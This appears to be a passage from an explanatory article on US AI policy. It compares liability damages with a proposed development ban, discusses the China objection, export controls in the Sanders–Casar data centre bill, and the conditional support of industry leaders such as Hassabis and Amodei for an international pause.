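The argument about China is much weaker against damages than against a ban. A Chinese company that sells AI in the United States faces the same liability rules as an American one, although a victim may struggle to collect if the company keeps its money in China. An American company selling in Brazil mostly faces Brazilian law. Damages therefore burden sales in a particular market, regardless of where the seller is based. They could still leave American companies with less to spend on research, but so far they have been small relative to those companies' revenue.

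A ban on development, by contrast, would stop American laboratories and leave Chinese ones free to continue. How much that matters depends partly on how far ahead the Americans are. Trump said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", which suggests that it could stay ahead despite a short delay. It might not stay ahead through a pause of several years, and the bill sets no deadline for the new department to finish its rules.

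Sanders and Casar want the government to seek an international ban and use export controls to slow other countries. The data centre bill would also prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable protections, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). This partly answers the objection, though China also makes its own chips.

Some company leaders say they would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. These promises commit them to little while no such agreement exists. Casar said that some in the industry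 had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Governments would have to agree on how to inspect each other's data centres before anyone could test whether the leaders' offer is sincere.
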